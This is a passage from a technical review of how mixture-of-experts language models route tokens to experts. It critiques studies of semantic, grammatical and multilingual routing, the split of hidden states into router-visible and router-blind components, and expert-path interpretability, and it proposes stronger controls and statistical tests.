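Suppose a layer selects $k$ of its $N$ experts for each token, and let $A$ and $B$ be the sets it selects for the two tokens under comparison. The overlap $o$ is the number of experts in both sets. Jaccard similarity divides that by the number of experts in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{o}{2k - o}$$

Two sets will share some experts by luck. If the layer chose both at random, each expert in $A$ would have a probability of $k/N$ of also being in $B$, so the average overlap would be

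$$E[o] = k \cdot \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

This comes to 0.5 experts for a layer that runs 2 of 8, like Mixtral's, and 0.25 for one that runs 8 of 256, like those of DeepSeek-R1. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, subtract this chance level and rescale the result, so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical sets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

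The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. It matters when models differ in size:

| Layer | Chance overlap | Overlap in this example | Jaccard | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 experts | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 of 256 experts | 0.25 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Both pairs of tokens share half of their experts, so Jaccard similarity gives them the same score. The normalised score accounts for the fact that sharing half is much less likely by chance with 256 experts. Both sets have to exclude the always-active shared experts, which would match for any two tokens.

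The chance level $k^2/N$ assumes an even load. If expert $i$ runs on a fraction $q_i$ of all tokens, two unrelated tokens share $\sum_i q_i^2$ experts on average, which is never less than $k^2/N$. In the invented layer from the discussion of standing committees, five of 64 experts run on every token and the other 59 share the three remaining places. Unrelated tokens then share about 5.15 of their 8 experts, compared with the 1 given by $k^2/N$, so their normalised score would be 0.59. A high score is therefore weak evidence by itself. A difference in score between two groups of pairs is better evidence, because the busy experts raise the scores of both groups.

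### One word in two senses

Olson and colleagues tested whether routing depends on meaning, using about 1,000 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context benchmark. The two sentences in each pair contain the same word, in either the same sense or different senses. For example, "carry" has different senses in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". If routing depended only on the word, the overlap in experts should be equally high for both kinds of pair.

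In many such sentences, the words that show which sense is meant come after the word itself. When the model processes "carry" in the camping sentence, it has not yet reached "gear". Olson and colleagues therefore asked the model to define the word in its context and began the answer for it with "Sure! Here is the definition of the word", followed by the word again. Both prompts then end with the same token or tokens, and the whole sentence comes before them. For reasoning models, they used a similar opening that imitates the start of a chain of thought.

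They ran six models from three families. The fourth column below shows how many experts a gap of 0.06 in the normalised score corresponds to under their formula.

| Model | Routed experts per token | Chance overlap | A gap of 0.06, in experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 of 256 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Mixtral 8x7B and 8x22B | 2 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
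| Llama-4-Maverick | 1 of 128 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

In all six, overlap was higher when the word kept its sense, and the difference averaged over layers was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The difference was largest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. The layer-by-layer curves are much noisier for the Llama models, as one would expect, because they use only one routed expert per token and so two tokens overlap either completely or not at all in a given layer.

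However, a word's sense has only a small effect on its route. Olson and colleagues plot the average gaps on a scale marked from 0 to 0.06. A gap of 0.06 is less than half an expert out of eight in DeepSeek-R1 and about a tenth of an expert out of two in Mixtral. The scores are high in both conditions, roughly 0.7 and above for the Mixtral models. Frequently used experts and the prompts' shared wording may explain some of this, but the high scores also fit the older finding that a word's identity largely determines its route.

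They report that the effect generally grows with model size, with Llama-4-Scout as an exception. The six models can't establish this, because they also differ in family, training data and number of experts. They also suggest that earlier studies may have missed semantic routing because models with 8 to 32 experts can't specialise finely enough. But they found the effect in Mixtral too, which has only eight experts, so the controlled comparison probably matters more than the extra experts.

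Sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to be about the same things. The study's example pairs "you must carry your camping gear" with "He carries your camping gear". Both also contain "your", "camping" and "gear", and the sentence about sound contains none of these. By the time the model reaches the repeated word at the end, attention may have brought in information about camping, and the router could be responding to that. Olson and colleagues don't control for how similar the paired sentences are, so their result shows that context affects routing but not that the word's sense does.

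Separating the two would take pairs in which sense and subject vary independently. Each cell below gives a sentence to compare with "She carried the boat across the lake":

| | Same subject matter | Different subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Same sense** | He carried the canoe to the shore | He carried the files into court |
| **Different sense** | The sound carried across the lake | The motion carried by two votes |

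If sense matters, the sentence about files should overlap more with the original than the sentence about votes does, and the sentence about the canoe should overlap more than the one about the sound. If only the subject matters, the differences should be between columns. The definition prompt also complicates the result, because a model has to represent the sense of "carry" before defining it. Its routing at that point may therefore be more sensitive to meaning than when the word just appears in a sentence.

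A second experiment, using a benchmark called SWORDS, keeps the sentence and changes the word. In "My last show was glorious!", for example, "glorious" might be replaced with "splendid", which is equivalent in meaning, or "notable", which is not. In all six models, the equivalent word shared more experts with the original than the non-equivalent word did (p < 0.0001). The surrounding sentence can't explain this difference because it stays the same, but the words themselves could. "Glorious" and "splendid" probably have similar vectors before the model has read any context, so a router that ignored context could produce the same result. The Word-in-Context pairs are therefore better evidence of sensitivity to context. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports a related result for punctuation, in which the same colon can follow different expert paths.

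Olson and colleagues also looked for experts tied to styles of reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1 work through a simulated science task, collected 200,000 tokens with their internal vectors, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors entering the router in layer 7. The feature that responded most to "Wait" also responded to "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which they interpret as a pattern of doubt and double-checking. Experts 133 and 136 were each among the five most common experts for eight of the ten tokens listed for this feature. But expert 136 was also among the top five for all ten tokens listed for an unrelated feature that responds to "UUID", "formatted" and "restrictions". This suggests that expert 136 is selected often in general, rather than specifically for doubt. Its base rate over the whole task would help settle this.

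### Grammatical categories in a small bilingual model

The same problem of word identity affects tests of grammar. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained their own English–German model with 86.4 million parameters and four mixture-of-experts layers that each run 3 of 8 experts. They compared lexical, grammatical and syntactic tokens. Lexical tokens are mostly irregular forms that a speaker has to memorise, such as "drew". Grammatical tokens follow a rule, such as regular past tenses and auxiliaries that agree with their subject. Syntactic tokens include subordinating conjunctions and the heads of certain subordinate clauses.

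Their measure is the mutual information between expert and category, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$MI(E;C) = \sum_{e}\sum_{c} p(e,c)\,\log\frac{p(e,c)}{p(e)\,p(c)}$$

$p(e,c)$ comes from the router's softmax over all eight experts, before the top-k cut, so the result describes the probabilities the router assigns rather than which experts it selects. Zero means that average routing is the same for every category. With three equally common categories and natural logarithms, the maximum is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

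They trained one version on English first and added German gradually, and trained the other on a fixed mixture from the start.

| Layer | English first | Mixed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.260 |
| 7 | 0.021 | 0.074 |

For the English-first model, they shuffled the category labels between sentences 1,000 times. No shuffle reached the observed value in any layer, and the shuffled values averaged 0.0004 or less. They also trained versions with different routers. The value for layer 5 fell to 0.002 when the experts were chosen at random, but only to 0.027, about a quarter of the English-first figure, when the router was frozen at its initial random weights. An untrained router can therefore look specialised, because different words have different vectors and even an arbitrary linear map sends them to different experts. This makes a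 frozen router a stricter baseline than random selection.

The test sentences weaken the conclusion about grammar because they reuse so few test words. Gopinath and colleagues generated the sentences with GPT-5.1 and checked them with a parser. No sentence is duplicated, but the 3,000 English conjunction records contain only 21 different test words, and the 1,500 records of auxiliary agreement contain only 17. A router that responded only to a few dozen common words would separate the categories without responding to grammar. Shuffling labels between sentences doesn't test for this, since it also breaks the link between a word such as "because" and its category. A better test would give all the sentences containing "because" the same shuffled label, or measure routing on words left out of the first analysis. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated category from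 token identity, frequency, morphology and part of speech.

They partly checked the effect of frequency by comparing irregular with regular English verbs within three frequency bands. In the English-first model, the mutual information in layer 5 was 0.015 for frequent verbs, 0.021 for medium ones and 0.226 for rare ones, so the most common verbs evidently don't produce the whole effect. But if the rare band contains few distinct verbs, its high value could come from word identity alone.

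Their test set contains minimal pairs, in which each correct sentence has a partner with a wrong form of the test word or with the conjunction deleted. But they compare routing between categories, not between the two members of each pair, so their results don't show whether any expert responds to an error.

Retraining the mixed-text model with the same recipe and data but a second random seed changed the mutual information in layer 5 from 0.646 to 0.078 for English and from 0.112 to 0.213 for German. The new model hardly sorted English words, which the first had sorted strongly. The peak in layer 5 recurred, but a finding about which language has specialised experts may hold for only one trained copy. Halving the weight of the load-balancing penalty raised the English-first figure from 0.115 to 0.148, which fits the expectation that balancing works against specialisation.

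### Where routing separates languages

Researchers usually compare languages using parallel text, which keeps the subject matter the same. Translations aren't minimal pairs, because they differ in words, word order and often script, so researchers compare average routing over the whole text rather than token by token.

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that expert selection differs most between languages in the first and last layers and is more alike in the middle. For languages it handles badly, such as Bambara, the model makes less use of the experts that serve its best languages. Two 2026 studies found the same pattern across layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and runs 8 of 128 experts in each. One of them, *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), used 900 reading-comprehension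 items with translations. It measured the similarity between two languages as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their expert selection rates. Similarity was highest in the middle layers for every language pair shown, and it fell most in the first and last layers for distant languages.

The other paper, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026), ran 1,300 parallel chunks of Hebrew and English, mainly from TED talks, through the base version of the same model. It also tested Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which combines ordinary attention layers with Mamba-2 layers. The cosine similarity between the two languages' expert usage, averaged over layers, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.82 for Nemotron. Similarity was lowest in the last layers of both models. Only Qwen also had a clear dip in the earliest layers, so language separation near the output looks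 more general than separation near the input.

Word-level routing is enough to explain a dip in similarity in the early layers. Hebrew and English have no letters in common, so they share few tokens, and a router that responds to token identity will separate them. The last layers prepare the output, which is in one language or the other. The similarity in the middle layers is more interesting because the router sends words with no letters in common to much the same experts. These are also the layers where Olson and colleagues found that context had the largest effect on a repeated word.

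Busy experts alone could produce this similarity. Suppose that Hebrew and English split the other 59 experts with no overlap in the invented layer where five experts run on every token. The cosine similarity of their usage would still be about 0.94. If the middle layers had more busy experts than other layers, similarity would peak there whatever the languages had in common. The evidence for Qwen counts against this explanation. Chen and colleagues report that routing entropy is fairly stable through the early and middle layers and falls towards the end, so usage is most concentrated in the last layers. Similarity is lower there, which implies that the languages concentrate on different experts.

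Bar Joseph and colleagues found that this concentration was much stronger for Hebrew. Through most of the Qwen model, usage entropy was about 5.0 to 5.5 bits, equivalent to spreading the tokens evenly over 32 to 45 of the 128 experts. In the final layers it dropped sharply for Hebrew but not for English. Japanese showed a similar drop. After further training on a mixture of 60% Hebrew and 40% English, the drop became smaller in Qwen and largely disappeared in Nemotron, whose average similarity rose to 0.96. The drop seems to depend at least partly on how much text in a language the model was trained on.

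Their design includes several checks that other studies could copy. They split each language's text in half at random and compare the halves as though they were two languages, which shows how much similarity to expect when the language is the same. They check that the gaps between languages in the deep layers exceed one standard deviation across chunks. They also count tokens per character and per word, because a tokeniser that cuts Hebrew into smaller pieces would alter the routing statistics by itself, though they still list this problem as a limitation. The stated sample sizes are inconsistent, since 1,300 chunks of 250 to 350 words would contain at least 325,000 words per language, while the paper gives 100,000 to 160,000 tokens.

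### Language-exclusive experts

Similarity scores describe a layer, and a profile needs results for single experts. Chen and colleagues take the 15 experts that each of ten languages uses most in a layer. If $p_i^{(\ell)}$ is the rate at which expert $i$ runs on tokens of language $\ell$, its normalised rate is

$$W_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{p_i^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} p_i^{(\ell')}}$$

An expert counts as exclusive to a language if this value exceeds 0.4, and as shared if no language reaches that level. The number of exclusive experts follows the same pattern as the similarity results, with many in the early and late layers and few in the middle.

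"Exclusive" is a strong word for this threshold, because an expert can meet it and still run on every language. With ten languages, the expert's rate on one must be more than six times its average rate on the other nine, which is a marked preference. An expert could even count as exclusive to two languages at once, with 0.45 each.

The threshold also affects the paper's claim that low-resource languages like Swahili and Bengali depend on exclusive experts while German, French and Spanish mostly use shared ones. An expert that ran equally often on German, French and Spanish, and never on the other seven languages, would have a normalised rate of 0.33 for each and count as shared. Swahili has no close relative among the ten, so an expert that ran only on Swahili and related languages would count as exclusive to Swahili. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the choice of languages, and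 adding Zulu and Xhosa would test that. The paper is also inconsistent about which languages have the most exclusive experts. They are English and Chinese in the main text, but the low-resource languages in the appendix.

Language family and script are also hard to separate. In the final layer, Chen and colleagues found similar routing for Russian and Ukrainian, which are related and both use Cyrillic, and for Chinese and Japanese, which aren't related but share many characters. The second pair suggests that a shared script, or the shared tokens it makes possible, is at least part of the cause.

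Bar Joseph and colleagues use a different index. If $u$ is an expert's average router probability on Hebrew tokens and $v$ is its average on English tokens, the index is

$$\frac{u - v}{u + v}$$

They call an expert specialised if its index is above 0.1 or below −0.1, meaning one language's average is at least 1.22 times the other's. For Qwen they count 28 Hebrew experts, 44 English ones and 56 shared ones. But the index averages each expert number over all layers, which mixes unrelated experts, so these counts don't describe real experts. A strong Hebrew expert in layer 3 can cancel a strong English one with the same number in layer 40, so the 56 "shared" numbers could include many specialised experts. To count real experts, the index would have to be computed separately for each of the 6,144.

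### Building a set of inputs for one expert

A good input set for the medical expert tests the rival explanations. The sodium and salinity sentences control for numbers and syntax, and replacing "nephritis" with "a swollen kidney" removes the technical suffix. The set also needs neutral edits that swap one patient's name for another's, because some experts score so close to the top-k cutoff that almost any change can alter whether they are selected. The neutral pairs measure how often that happens.

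The control words also need to match the medical terms in frequency, because medical terms are rarer than most of the words that could replace them. The researcher can look up each word in a large corpus and choose a control of similar frequency with the same number of tokens. Equal token counts keep the later words in the same positions, so position can't explain a change in routing. Matching isn't always possible. Gopinath and colleagues tried to build frequency-balanced sets of irregular and regular verbs but gave up because the frequencies were too skewed to leave enough varied examples.

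If every medical sentence begins with "The patient", the expert may respond to that opening rather than to the medical content. A dozen templates are better than one, and breaking down the results by template shows whether a single one produces the effect. When the question concerns a category of words, 1,500 sentences built around 17 words are closer to 17 observations than to 1,500. Some words and templates should be held out of the first analysis and used to test its findings, since new sentences made from the same words test very little.

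The comparison for each expert uses only the pairs in which it runs on one version and not the other. Suppose that in 200 pairs an expert runs only on the medical version 24 times and only on the control 6 times. If the subject made no difference, the expert would be equally likely to run on either version in each of those 30 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability about 0.0014.

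That would be convincing if the researcher had chosen the expert in advance. In a search through all 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, chance alone could produce as many as nine with results this extreme. The Bonferroni correction, which is strict, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. This gives 0.000008, and the 30 pairs would then have to split 28 to 2. Alternatively, the researcher can swap the labels "medical" and "control" at random within pairs, making the same swaps for every expert, and record the most extreme result among all the experts. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a threshold that accounts for experts in a layer competing for the same places. The researcher can then test the few experts that pass on the held-out words and templates, correcting only for that smaller number of experts.

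## What the router's weights reveal about expert selection

Comparing how a model routes pairs of chosen inputs shows, one pair at a time, which changes affect an expert's selection. With an open-weight model, a researcher can also examine the router's matrix. The logits are that matrix times the hidden state, so the researcher can use algebra to work out which parts of the hidden state can affect selection, without running any text.

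### Splitting the hidden state

Each expert $i$ has a row $r_i$ in the router matrix $W_r$, called its router vector. The expert's logit is the dot product $h_i = r_i \cdot x$, so the hidden state $x$ affects it only through its component along $r_i$. Any part of $x$ perpendicular to every router vector therefore adds zero to every logit.

Suppose a layer has three-dimensional hidden states and two experts, A and B, with router vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and runs one expert per token. For the hidden state (2, 1, 5), the logits are 2 and 1, so A runs. The third component affects neither logit, so changing it from 5 to 50 or −5 can't change which expert runs. It can change A's output, though, because A processes the whole vector. If one row of A's $W_{\text{gate}}$ is (1, 0, 1), that row's output after Swish is about 7 for (2, 1, 5) and about −0.14 for (2, 1, −5).

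The split is easy to spot here because the router vectors lie along the axes. Real router vectors point in all directions and aren't perpendicular to one another. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, deals with this:

$$W_r = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

If we keep only the non-zero singular values, the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the router vectors. Projecting $x$ onto that space gives the router-visible component, and the router-blind component is the remainder:

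$$x_{\text{vis}} = V V^{\top} x, \qquad x_{\text{blind}} = x - V V^{\top} x$$

Since $V^{\top}V$ is the identity matrix, the blind component cancels out of the logits:

$$W_r\,x_{\text{blind}} = U\Sigma V^{\top}x - U\Sigma\,(V^{\top}V)\,V^{\top}x = 0$$

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey propose this split in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* and apply it to six models. The visible component has at most one dimension per expert, so it is a small part of the hidden state in all six models.

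| Model | Experts per layer | Dimensions of the hidden state | Largest possible visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 2,048 | 6.3% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 62 | 1,536 | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 4,096 | 3.1% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 2,880 | 1.1% |

### Normalisation, biases and common shifts

The guarantee holds for the vector that enters the router, which is normally a normalised copy of the residual stream. Ye and colleagues omit the normalisation and write the logits as a linear function of the residual stream. A common normalisation method divides the residual stream vector by its root-mean-square size, and the blind dimensions contribute to that size.

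If the vector before normalisation is (2, 1, 5) and both experts run, normalisation divides the vector by 3.16, the logits become 0.63 and 0.32, and the softmax gives gate weights of 0.58 and 0.42. If the 5 becomes 50, the logits shrink to 0.07 and 0.03 and the gate weights move to 0.51 and 0.49. A change in a blind dimension can therefore affect the gate weights, but it doesn't change the order of the experts, because dividing by a positive number preserves order.

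Selection biases complicate this further because they make the size of the logits matter as well as their order. The blind component of the normalised vector still has no effect, since a fixed bias adds the same amount to an expert's score for every token. Suppose only one expert runs and B has a bias of 0.2. In the original case, A is selected with a score of 0.63 to B's 0.52. After the 5 becomes 50, B is selected with 0.23 to A's 0.07. Researchers who want an exact split should therefore split the vector after normalisation.

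The visible component also includes a shift common to all logits, which usually has no effect because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the top-k choice nor the softmax over the selected experts. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, remove this shift by subtracting the average router vector from each row of the matrix before they decompose it. For N experts, the remaining space has at most N − 1 dimensions. In the invented layer, only the difference between the first two coordinates remains, so the layer routes (7, 6, 5) exactly as it routes (2, 1, 5). In the four models they tested, the reduced component reproduced every top-k choice.

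This refinement doesn't apply to every model. In models that use sigmoid scores and selection biases, such as Kimi K3, shifting all the logits by the same amount can change which experts are selected. Suppose experts A and B have logits of 2 and 1, which give scores of 0.88 and 0.73. If B has a selection bias of 0.2 and A has none, B's total is 0.93 and it ranks above A. If both logits drop by 2, the scores become 0.50 and 0.27, and A ranks above B by 0.50 to 0.47.

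### What probes find in each component

The algebra doesn't show what information the two components carry, so Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a vector. They used about two million tokens of web text and had the probes predict the top-ranked expert in either the same layer or the next one.

| Component given to the probe | Accuracy for this layer's expert | Accuracy for the next layer's expert |
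|---|---|---|
| Visible | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% is expected, because the visible component determines the logits and a linear probe should therefore recover the top-ranked expert almost every time. A much lower figure would have suggested a mistake in the code. The other three figures are empirical findings, since algebraically any of them could have been higher or lower.

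The blind component can predict the current choice without affecting it, because the two components' values can be correlated across tokens even though their directions are perpendicular. Suppose that colons in clock times have the hidden state (2, 1, 5) in the invented layer and colons in computer code have (1, 2, −5). The router sends the clock times to A and the code to B. A probe given only the third coordinate will predict every choice correctly, but flipping that coordinate's sign would not change the router's choices. High probe accuracy is therefore evidence only of correlation.

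The blind component can affect expert selection in the next layer, because the residual stream carries it forward and the next router has different router vectors. If one of those vectors is (0, 0, 1), the 5 that was irrelevant in this layer becomes a logit in the next. Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that experts transform the blind "content" into the next layer's "control" signal. The probes can't establish that, because the residual stream would carry the blind component forward even if the experts added nothing, and attention also changes the vector before the next router. Recomputing the next layer's choice without the experts' output would test how much they contribute.

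They also describe the 35% as almost no information about the next layer's choice, which seems too strong. With 32 to 128 experts chosen equally often, guessing would be right 1–3% of the time. The blind component also has 15 to 89 times as many dimensions as the visible one in these models, so a probe on it gets far more input.

For a fairer comparison, Labzin and colleagues compared the router's component with the same number of principal components, the directions in which hidden states vary most. Predictions from one layer to the next explained 79–86% of the variance in the principal components, but only 37–54% in the router's component. However, the router's component recovered at least 99% of the selected experts, while the principal components recovered only 41–80%. So the information used for routing does change faster than the bulk of the hidden state, and its small size isn't the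 whole reason.

Part of that change is only a change of coordinates. Labzin and colleagues rotated each layer's routing component so that the same tokens lined up as closely as possible across layers. A single linear rule for moving from any layer to the next then worked 79–90% as well as separate rules for every pair of layers. When they shuffled the tokens before aligning the layers, the benefit almost disappeared. The routing signal seems to change fairly regularly across layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer discards it and starts again.

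Ye and colleagues also looked for surface features: the language of the text, the identity of the token (for the 100 most common tokens) and its position in the sequence. In all six models, the blind component carried most of this information. The gap between the two components was widest in the middle layers, which fits the earlier finding that different languages share experts mainly in those layers. But the blind component has 94–99% of the dimensions, so it would probably carry most of the information about almost anything. A random subspace with as many dimensions as the router's would be a better baseline. If it carried noticeably more information about language than the visible component does, that would show that routers are less sensitive to the directions that encode language than chance would predict.

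Ye and colleagues also found that router weights tend to be largest in the dimensions where hidden states have the largest values, with an average correlation of about 0.6. Probes that used only the top 2% of dimensions by size predicted the top-ranked expert 31–78% of the time in the layers listed, against 1–6% for a random 2%. For OLMoE, 40 dimensions were enough to predict about half of all choices. Ye and colleagues call these dimensions "causally sufficient", but a probe that is wrong half the time doesn't support that, and even an accurate probe would show only that the dimensions predict the choice. The direct test is to blank out all the other dimensions and rerun the router.

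### Expert paths

Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts, so unrelated tokens have to share them. Ye and colleagues argue that a sequence of top-ranked experts can be much more specific than a single expert, because each layer's router sorts tokens along different directions. They define an expert path as the list of top-ranked experts that a token visits over consecutive layers. Their central claim is that paths are monosemantic, unlike single experts, which are polysemantic, and that the path is therefore the natural unit to interpret.

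Their best-known example is the colon. They collected 500 paths of the token ":" through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some colons marked a type in Python code, some introduced a list, and others separated hours from minutes. When the paths are plotted as lines from layer to layer, the three uses form visibly different bundles. The plotting method reorders the experts in each layer to reduce crossings, which makes any bundle look tidier, but all three plots use the same order, so the differences between them are real.

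Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) found in *What MoE Routing Controls* that, in the same model, the router sent the three uses of the colon to different experts in 26 of the 32 layers they examined. Forcing a colon in code onto the clock-time path made the model write digits. Token identity therefore doesn't determine the route. The router may be responding to the preceding token rather than to the colon's function, since a colon in a clock time always follows a digit and a colon in a type annotation usually follows a name. Bible verses ("3:16"), scores and ratios also put a colon between digits, so comparing their paths with the clock-time path would help separate the two explanations.

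For a broader test, Ye and colleagues took ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text and grouped the tokens that followed identical paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). A third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. They say thousands of groups are similarly coherent.

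Dividing tokens this finely should produce narrow groups, even striking ones like these. With 32 experts and nine layers there are $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, possible paths, which is 3.5 million for every token in the sample. Real routing is far more predictable than that, but even with only four realistic options at each layer after the first, there would be about two million paths, with an average of five tokens each. By comparison, a single expert in one layer is the top choice for over 300,000 of the same tokens. Comparing path groups with single-expert groups shows that small groups are more uniform than enormous ones, which would be true for almost any sensible way of grouping tokens.

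The share of tokens in coherent groups matters too. Five thousand groups of 100 tokens would cover only 5% of the sample, and a profile based on them would leave out most of what the model does.

Ye and colleagues ran a test that controls for how finely tokens are grouped. In each layer, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters three times, using the visible component alone, the blind component alone, and the full hidden state. For each version, they grouped the tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. They then sampled 100 groups per version and had an automated scorer discard the uninterpretable ones.

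| Vectors used for clustering | Interpretable groups | Distinct tokens among ten sampled from a group |
|---|---|---|
| Visible component | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Full hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |
| Blind component | at least 95% | 1.1 |

Groups built from the blind component are as easy to interpret as those built from the visible one, so interpretability alone doesn't show that paths are special. The visible groups contain different words with a related role, whereas the blind groups mostly repeat one word. This seems to me the strongest result in the paper, and it is narrower than the abstract's statement that the visible clusters are "substantially more monosemantic". Larger groups have more room for different words, so a follow-up should match the groups for size.

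The test also doesn't show that the path is needed. A researcher could check this by splitting the visible component in one layer into as many clusters as there are paths. If those clusters were just as coherent, the benefit would come from using many small clusters, and following a token through nine layers would add little.

All of these paths include only the top-ranked expert, although gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per token and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight. Two tokens can therefore share a path and differ in every other expert. The lower-ranked choices also seem to depend on different information. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) kept only the strongest 1,200 of 2,048 directions in hidden states from the tenth layer of several models. The top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.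 A profile of top-1 paths therefore describes the part of routing that depends on the strongest directions, and may miss finer distinctions that the other experts respond to.

### Specialisation as a result of hidden-state geometry

Wang and colleagues use the same linearity for a more sceptical argument. If two hidden states are close together, a linear router has to give them similar logits:

$$\lVert W_r x_i - W_r x_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert W_r \rVert \, \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

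Here $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector. The paper's version of the bound is tighter because it uses only the directions in which real hidden states vary. According to this explanation, an expert receives mostly medical text because the model gives medical tokens similar hidden states, and the routing mechanism adds no further specialisation.

They checked this on every pair of tokens from 16 web texts, in the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar logits, but so did some pairs with different hidden states. They found the same pattern for whole texts when they compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones. The visible-blind split explains the asymmetry, since two hidden states that differ only in their blind components have identical logits however far apart they are. The evidence therefore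 supports calling hidden-state similarity sufficient for similar expert usage, but not "both necessary and sufficient", as the abstract does.

Similar logits don't guarantee the same experts. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selected set stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest rejected one. With logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and two experts selected, that gap is 0.5, so changes below 0.25 don't alter the selection.

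Wang and colleagues then argue that the resulting patterns are hard to interpret. They took solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 competition problems and compared which experts handled most of each text. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of their main experts, about the same as solutions to different problems by one model. When one model solved the same problem repeatedly, its solutions overlapped far more.

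This is good evidence against an expert specializing in a subject such as combinatorics. Routing may still be interpretable, because an expert profile could describe an author's habits of wording and layout.

Wang and colleagues also found that routing on prompts can differ from routing during generation, which matters to anyone who profiles experts on prompts alone. While processing the input, gpt-oss-20b's later layers used almost identical experts for a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but the routes diverged once the model began to write. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it substantially on the model's answers. The researchers suspect that the cause is gpt-oss's fixed format for starting an answer, and they found no comparable collapse in routing in ERNIE-4.5,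 a model without that kind of reasoning.

The geometric account and the path claim are mostly compatible. A path is a coarse record of where a token's hidden state lies in nine small subspaces, so monosemantic paths would be a fact about hidden-state geometry. Ye and colleagues also group individual tokens by role, while the 60% figure comes from comparing expert usage over whole solutions, in which tokens with the same roles appear whatever the problem. The two papers agree that context affects routing. Wang and colleagues found that "apple" in everyday text and in code shared most experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b and fewer in later ones.

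They do disagree about how hopeful to be. Wang and colleagues say that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which nobody has managed. If Ye and colleagues are right, the visible component leaves out much of the lexical detail, so it could be easier to interpret than the full hidden state. The cluster test gives this some support. Lasy and colleagues, who predict routing from sparse-autoencoder features, also find that a single expert covers many unrelated concepts, but this finding doesn't show that paths solve the problem.

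"Myth" is also a misleading word, because Wang and colleagues' argument is about why experts specialise, not whether they do. An expert that handles most medical tokens because those tokens' hidden states lie close together is still a medical expert.

### How routers and experts shape each other

The geometric account treats hidden states as given, but training shapes the hidden states, the router and the experts together. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show how closely the last two are linked. When the router selects expert $i$ for a token, the training gradients for the expert's router vector $r_i$ and for each row $w_{i,k}$ of its $W_{\text{gate}}$ are both multiples of the same hidden state:

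$$\nabla_{r_i} L = \gamma_i\,x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}} L = \delta_{i,k}\,x$$

Although $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ differ, both sets of weights accumulate contributions from the same tokens during training. An expert should therefore respond more strongly to tokens that its router vector scores highly, and it does in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Ahrac and colleagues removed the router vector's direction from the inputs of the selected experts while keeping the selection and gate weights fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing other directions taken from the experts' own weights typically did. The experts evidently use the router vector's direction in their computation, which weakens the description of the visible component as pure control. Although the algebra guarantees that the blind component has no part in routing,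 the visible component can still affect more than routing.

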